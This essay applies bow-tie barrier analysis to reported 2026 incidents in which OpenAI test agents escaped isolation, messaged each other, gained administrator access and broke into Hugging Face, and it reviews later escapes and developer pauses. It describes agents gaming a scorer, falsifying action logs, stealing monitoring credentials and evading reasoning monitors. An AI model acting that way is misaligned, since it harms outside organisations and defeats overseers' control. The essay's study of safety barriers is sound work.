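Under the EU Code, a serious incident can oblige a developer to reassess a model, but someone still has to work out which part of the old justification was wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and had never extended another to tests of this kind, while other safeguards were running but failed. These problems count against different claims, and engineers in industries such as oil and chemicals use a bow-tie diagram to distinguish such problems.

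### The parts of a bow-tie

The diagram has a knot in the middle and fans out on both sides. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a 2018 guide from the engineering bodies CCPS and the Energy Institute, names eight elements of the diagram. The examples here are a petrol tank and the office assistant.

| Element | Petrol tank | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: something that could do harm | Petrol in the tank | An assistant that can read payroll files |
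| Threat: a possible cause of losing control | A delivery goes on too long | The assistant tries to email a file to a supplier |
| Top event: the loss of control | The tank overflows | The file leaves the firm |
| Consequence: the harm that may follow | A fire | A thief uses the bank details |
| Prevention barrier: stops the threat from causing the top event | A system that shuts off the flow | The monitor |
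| Mitigation barrier: stops or limits the consequence | A wall that holds the spilled petrol | The bank blocks suspicious payments |
| Degradation factor: weakens a barrier | The level sensor corrodes | A plug-in gives the assistant a route around the monitor |
| Degradation control: protects a barrier from such a factor | Regular inspection | A review of new plug-ins |

Threats are on the left, and a line runs from each one through the prevention barriers to the top event in the middle. More lines run from the top event through the mitigation barriers to the consequences on the right.

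It is easy to draw too many barriers. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper about the guide, shows a drilling contractor's diagram with 52 of them, which could convince managers that an accident was impossible. The guide therefore says that a barrier must be effective, meaning that it can completely stop the threat by itself; independent of the threat and of the other barriers on the same line; and auditable, so that someone can check whether it works. Under these rules, a threat usually has one to five barriers. Training doesn't count as a barrier because it only helps people operate the real ones.

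An active barrier also has to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. An alarm only detects the problem, so a tank will still overflow if the alarm rings and nobody shuts the valve.

For a safety case, the conditions amount to claims that the safeguard is strong enough, that it doesn't fail together with the other safeguards, and that records show it is in place and working.

### What happened

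OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other on an internal service. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the internal service, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again.

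*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the prototype led the attack.

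Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

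The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off access on 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company realised that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

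Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full check of how its safeguards performed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They state that the report identifies any redactions important to their conclusions.

### The state of each barrier

In a bow-tie diagram of the incident, the hazard is a group of agents with strong hacking skills. One threat is that an agent with an impossible task looks for a way to cheat. The top event is that agents reach the internet without permission, and the consequence is a break-in at another company.

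Johnson and colleagues describe an oil company's colour code for the condition of its barriers, which has separate colours for barriers that don't work and barriers that somebody has deactivated. The table below makes a similar distinction. OpenAI's report doesn't contain a safety case for the evaluation, so the claims in the table are reconstructions.

| Barrier | State | Claim defeated |
|---|---|---|
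| Production safeguards, such as request filters and a second model that reviews actions | Switched off | None, if the safety case said they would be off |
| Isolation from the internet | Present but insufficient | The environment keeps agents off the internet |
| Isolation from other agents | Present but insufficient | Each agent works alone |
| Permissions | Present but insufficient | Agents can't gain administrator access |
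| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Absent | A monitor reads the reasoning in every dangerous test |
| Security monitoring | Present but insufficient | OpenAI notices an escape before it harms outsiders |
| Detection by Hugging Face | Successful, after some losses | None of OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's response | Present but insufficient | OpenAI stops an escape before it harms outsiders |

OpenAI switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about how well those safeguards work. But it contradicts the assumption that the remaining barriers were strong enough, which had made switching the safeguards off seem acceptable.

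OpenAI later tested the safeguards that had been missing. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and tools made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Even seven might have been too many, because a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems and hundreds of others then joined in.

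The safeguard isolating the environment from the internet was in place and had just been repaired. On 6 July, the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI attributes the later escape to a different, previously unknown flaw. The escape disproves the claim that the environment keeps agents off the internet, but the narrower claim that the repair closed the routes agents had used in June could still be true. An engineer who confused the two claims might close one more route and restart the evaluation, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

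The broader claim had been false since at least 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The May event did little visible harm, so a severity threshold would probably have missed it. A trigger attached to the isolation claim would have required a reassessment as soon as the internal team noticed the unauthorised access.

Isolation between agents failed in another way. Wijk and colleagues understand that the shared service was never explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. If so, the claim that each agent worked alone lacked adequate support even before any agent sent a message, and a design review could have found the gap.

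Hugging Face's detection ended the intrusion, but it doesn't explain the whole decline in the attack, because a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. The detection also doesn't support a claim about OpenAI's safeguards. A developer that counted the victim's security team among its own barriers would be relying on something it doesn't control and can't audit.

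OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. That limited further damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure, but Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days earlier.

### Was the model unmonitored?

According to a subheading in Constantin's article on OpenAI's safety rules, the model that escaped "was never being monitored". In the article's text, Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on it because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

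This is right about monitoring of the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works. OpenAI has monitors that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI used them mainly on its staff's coding agents, and it was not running them on this evaluation.

But security monitoring was running in the research environment and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, which is closer to OpenAI's own account.

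On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected a problem and the responders found its source, but the safeguard failed when they judged the alert unimportant. Adding a monitor would be the obvious repair if nothing had been watching the agents, but here the same people could have dismissed a second alert too. Stopping one evaluation is a minor disruption compared with a break-in at another company, so even a small chance that the alert mattered would have justified a pause.

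OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and an alert only stops an attack if somebody acts on it. The monitor wasn't in place in July, so the claim that it was is false for that month, and the claim that it would have worked is still mostly untested.

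### Three barriers with one cause

Suppose a test environment has three barriers, and each fails on one occasion in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in a thousand occasions. Now suppose that on 5% of occasions some shared cause disables all three at once, and that on the other 95% they fail independently as before. The probability becomes

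0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, which is 51 times as high. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely help, since the total would still be 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 2.6%.

Testing the barriers one at a time might not reveal this shared cause. Each would fail in about 14.5% of tests instead of 10%, and a team could easily attribute the four or five extra failures in 100 tests to chance. A single joint failure is much better evidence, because it is 51 times as likely if the shared cause exists as it is if the barriers are independent. This gives the claim of independence a score of −1.7 on I. J. Good's measure.

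The incident had at least three possible shared causes. One was the internal service that both isolation from the internet and isolation between agents relied on. Another was the decision to measure maximum ability, which removed the request filters, the production instructions and the review of actions together. A diagram that showed those three safeguards as independent barriers would have been wrong for every evaluation of this kind.

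The third was what people at OpenAI believed about the models. Pachocki said the reasoning monitor was missing because the company had underestimated the model. The same belief may also have influenced the decision not to stop the run in June and the restart in July, though OpenAI doesn't say so. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that management and safety culture can make barriers depend on each other even if engineers consider them independent. Adding a second firewall doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

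A barrier must also be independent of the threat, which is harder if the threat can interfere with it. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all apparently small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. These two statements are difficult to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from those the investigators received. If a monitor relied on records that an agent could falsify, the barrier would be neither independent nor fully auditable.

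Even real independence may not be enough against so many agents. If three barriers all fail once in a thousand attempts, and 1,200 agents each make one separate attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

The agents in July shared what they found, so one success could help hundreds of others. A safety case that gives the chance of failure per agent should therefore also state how many agents will run and whether they can learn from each other.

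OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. This is sensible, but the table above shows why a developer would need evidence that the controls are independent. The developer could, for example, disable the shared service in a drill and check which controls still work. It could also give someone outside the research team the authority to stop an evaluation, so that the test and the response don't both depend on the same optimistic belief.

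### Are bow-ties too simple?

Safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson and Erik Hollnagel object to models that treat an accident as a chain of events, in which a threat passes through one failed barrier after another until it causes harm. In a complex organisation, people and machines keep affecting each other, and those interactions can cause an accident without any single part breaking first.

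The July incident illustrates this objection. OpenAI had trained the research prototype during the weeks when agents could reach the internet and exchange messages without permission. Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the prototype. A weak barrier in the spring may therefore have helped produce a model better at finding weak barriers in July. On a simple bow-tie diagram, the threat moves from left to right, and nothing prompts the analyst to ask whether a failed barrier will strengthen the next threat.

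CCPS and the Energy Institute reply that people infer a linear theory of accidents from the way a bow-tie looks, but the method doesn't require one. Barriers may operate in sequence even if the process that weakens them has many feedback loops. An analyst can study that process with another method and record the result on the diagram. The guide names STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control, as one possible basis for that study. STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, examines who controls a process, what information they receive, what they believe about the process, and which actions could be unsafe to take or to omit.

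For the alert on 27 June, an STPA analyst would treat the on-call staff as controllers and stopping the run as a control action they didn't take. The analyst would ask what the staff knew about the events of May and what they thought an ordinary evaluation looked like. OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages, although an internal team had seen some of that activity in May. On the bow-tie, this failure to pass on information could appear as a degradation factor on the response barrier, with a rule for reporting such observations as its control.

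The reply is convincing that a bow-tie can include the feedback from training, but less convincing that analysts will include it, because they have to suspect the feedback before drawing it and the standard diagram offers little help in finding it. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), a preprint, proposes extending the diagram to represent such interactions. No published study seems to test bow-ties together with STPA, so the case for combining them rests mostly on the fact that they help answer different questions. The bow-tie shows a reviewer that isolation was present but insufficient, and which claim that defeats. Control analysis is more likely to explain why OpenAI had evidence against that claim in May and was still relying on isolation in July.

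## What developers reassessed after the incidents of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline, and the company doesn't seem to have paused anything. In September, a model in training escaped a strengthened environment, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Both escapes contradicted the claim that the environment was isolated, but no published rule explains why only the second led to a pause. In that year's clearest case of a developer invoking a written trigger, the trigger was based on a model's capabilities rather than on an incident.

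### How long each step took

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | First decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May | About 26 May | By 26 August | No reported pause |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Containment on 20 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Halted some tests and training by 31 August |
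| Astra may have Critical cyber capability | Tests in early August | 6 August | 7 August | Paused some Astra work by 7 August |
| A model in training gets past OpenAI's network controls | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Stopped training on 20 September |

The first and third rows show different failures. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the May escape almost immediately, but the information didn't lead to a decision. Anthropic was slow to notice, since some of its tests had gone wrong about three months before it told anyone. Better monitoring could shorten a delay like Anthropic's but not one like OpenAI's. Nearly all these dates come from the developers.

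### OpenAI's review after July

OpenAI began its July reassessment partly because of its own security alert on 19 July and partly by luck, since Hugging Face had publicly described the intrusion three days earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the company would have taken to connect the alert with Hugging Face without that disclosure.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and decided separately when each kind of work could resume. This resembles a nuclear contractor's first duty, which is to make the facility safe before finishing the investigation.

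OpenAI didn't cite a clause that required this pause. On 28 July, it promised to take its findings to two oversight bodies under the Preparedness Framework, but only after completing its review. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is too generous about May, when the team that saw agents on the internet could already tell that the access was forbidden, though it may not have been able to see where it would lead.

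The most useful change was OpenAI's rule for responding to alerts from its new monitor. The monitor inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

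On 27 June, the on-call staff had seen an alert and advised that the run could continue. Under the new rule, the run would stop unless they had good evidence for letting it continue. The agents could still have up to an hour. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools.

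However, the rule covers when staff should stop a run, not when they should reopen the safety argument. A team could stop the run, fix one flaw and restart without asking which claim had failed. OpenAI did roughly that between 5 and 7 July.

### The trigger that OpenAI did invoke

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, OpenAI paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

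This is the clearest link in 2026 between a written clause and a decision. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion, 25 days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level. The announcement led to precautions before anyone had proved the problem, much as a declaration that a nuclear safety analysis may be inadequate does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

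The clause would not have helped much in July, though. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, one step below Critical, and Sol still took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A trigger based on capability can miss a less capable model that behaves badly.

OpenAI's reasons for pausing other training are less clear. On 18 August, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run. In the announcement, OpenAI named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for urgency. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

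These explanations are compatible, since the incident may have shown OpenAI how little time it had to prepare for Astra. But they leave open whether OpenAI would have paused if Astra had turned out weaker. If it would not have, the next escape by a merely High model might not lead to a pause.

Fortune also reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level so that it could work out further safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra training and tests continue because they met the stricter controls. That was reasonable if the controls were good enough, but outsiders couldn't check them at the time.

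Before OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, it tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. It used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and planted tempting targets nearby. OpenAI reports that Sol, without production safeguards, pursued the targets in 56% of tests and that Astra pursued them in none.

That is a large improvement, but its strength as evidence depends on the number of tests. A result of zero in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,200 agents like those in July would include about 36 attackers, and in July a single agent found the first way in. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use.

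### The escape in September

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

About a month earlier, OpenAI had said it designed its new controls so that one compromised workload or service alone could not open a path to the internet. That narrow claim arguably survived, because a wrong setting isn't a "compromise". But the broader claim that the environment keeps models off the internet was false for at least the third time in four months.

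OpenAI's response in September seems closer to a claim-based trigger than anything it did earlier. The company stopped more of its work than it had after the attack in July, although the escape did far less damage. But it doesn't seem to have cited a clause, and press reports also link the pause to other events. TechCrunch, for example, links it to a series of incidents that included unauthorised access to government websites. The best explanation available is that management used its judgement.

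Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October.

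OpenAI made a narrow claim about the remaining risk. As quoted by The Tribune, it said it had found no way for agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. A hidden route that takes some effort may still exist, as may an easy route that the monitors would notice. The claim also relies on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a second safety organisation, reported an exploit, found in a pilot review earlier in the year, that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

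OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A nuclear contractor must submit its safety evaluation to the Department of Energy before lifting restrictions. No outside body had a similar chance to object before OpenAI's restart.

The company has also made two changes that don't depend on anyone noticing an escape. OpenAI said in November that it now believes frontier training should take place with no live internet access. It has built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In July, however, responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the evaluation, and a faster shutdown saves little time if most of the delay comes from deciding whether to order it.

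### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks.

The trigger was an internal test result, not a public incident, and it challenged the claim that the model stays within its authority. On 1 September, OpenAI had said that the original Astra was far better than Sol at this. GPT-6.1's failure doesn't contradict that statement, because GPT-6.1 is a different model, but it is evidence against assuming that an improvement in one version will carry over to the next. A safety case that reused the original Astra's result for GPT-6.1 would have been wrong.

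OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, the document that reports test results at release, says the model is better than the original at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi objects that OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the evasion, but he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they see both the reasoning and the actions.

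These results weaken the claim that reasoning monitors, a central part of OpenAI's repairs after July, will work on later models. OpenAI disclosed the results and released the model anyway, so it must have judged the remaining safeguards sufficient.

### Rewriting the documents

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company's main reason was that models were approaching or had reached thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The capability finding therefore prompted the rewrite at least as much as the incident did.

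It is also unclear who will apply the new text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

While the rewrite continued, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. The framework sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Such a process might have brought the May observation to someone with the authority to act. News of the escape four days later reached decision-makers the same day, but one quick response doesn't show that the process was the reason.

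In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The document's guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, which could give staff a reason to compare an incident with the safety case. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the document, and it doesn't seem to have published a safety case for that decision. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases.

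On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that this followed growing scrutiny of the Hugging Face attack, but the timing alone doesn't show that the attack caused the change.

There also seems to be no public record of whether any developer updated a Model Report under the EU Code because of these incidents. Those reports go to the AI Office, so a developer could have updated one without outsiders knowing.

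### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

Anthropic reported its own breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency, two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. The breaches defeated the claim that the tests could not reach real systems. OpenAI's disclosure may well have prompted Anthropic to look for them, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

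In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed this but did not require it. Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if no rule calls for it. Anthropic also refined the policy's approach to updates about individual models on 26 May, but that was about two months before it disclosed the breaches.

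Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. Counting the delay as a reassessment after the breaches would require evidence that this explanation is wrong.

Anthropic described a risk as "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" in the card for Opus 5.5. The breaches became public between the two releases, but Opus 5.5 is also a different model. Better skills, worse behaviour, weaker safeguards or a more cautious method could each have raised the rating. To attribute the change to the incidents, a reader would need to know that Anthropic had revised a particular estimate because of them, such as the chance that a test environment fails. The ratings alone don't show this, or how much the risk changed, since "very low" and "low" can't be converted into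 probabilities without further information.

Anthropic sometimes reassesses without an incident. In February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Its reason was similar to OpenAI's for acting on Astra in August.

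Meta's case became public in early August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that a model Meta was developing had broken into another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. It doesn't say when the break-in happened or what Meta re-examined afterwards.

A headline on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names one testing firm, Irregular, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. (The Hugging Face attack started inside OpenAI's own environment.) If the headline is right, the three companies' safety arguments all assumed that Irregular had set up its tests correctly. An incident at one company was then a good reason for the others to check their own tests, even if their models had nothing in common. The EU Code's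 reference to incidents with a "similar model" doesn't quite cover a failure that comes from a shared supplier.

ITPro also mentions that OpenAI's models hacked an Australian government website. It doesn't give the date or identify a clause, claim or document that OpenAI revised as a result. A company that discloses many incidents together may have re-examined each one, but outsiders can't tell which changes each incident led to.

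### Did developers do more than their rules required?

The developers have a good case that they did much more than the letter of their frameworks required. OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure of the model's capabilities, stopped all its most advanced training after an escape that did limited harm, and gave up a planned release. Anthropic halted tests although its policy didn't oblige it to. OpenAI says that its pause set it back against competitors, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

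Critics can accept all of this and still object that nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted an 11-day stop across its most capable models. Someone who had read every public OpenAI document on 19 September, and then learned that a model would gain limited internet access the next day, would have found no reason in those documents to expect it. The Critical clause concerns safeguards, and the monitoring rule requires staff to pause "the activity". The same discretion over how to respond allowed OpenAI to do too little in May.

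Outsiders also can't easily check whether the company did enough. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will test four claims, as quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards;
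- strong tests do not draw out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are a much better basis for reassessment than a general promise of safety, because specific events could defeat each one. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would falsify the third claim. The finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can sometimes evade monitoring bears on the fourth claim.

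The difficulty is the assessors' access to OpenAI. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

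Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which would show readers where evidence is missing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's team will work for four months, so its findings will come too late to influence the restart in October.

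Regulators have started to test the developers' account in court. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one incident can affect several organisations. By August, members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

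Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide rule that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. Common limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking more precautions than rivals.

OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

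For the first limit, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can monitor their models. That would make evidence of evasion directly relevant, which improves on a test of skill alone. But the proposed trigger is still a rise in capability. If a model below the next limit escaped from its environment, as Sol did in July, the developer would not have to demonstrate anything again until it built a more capable one.
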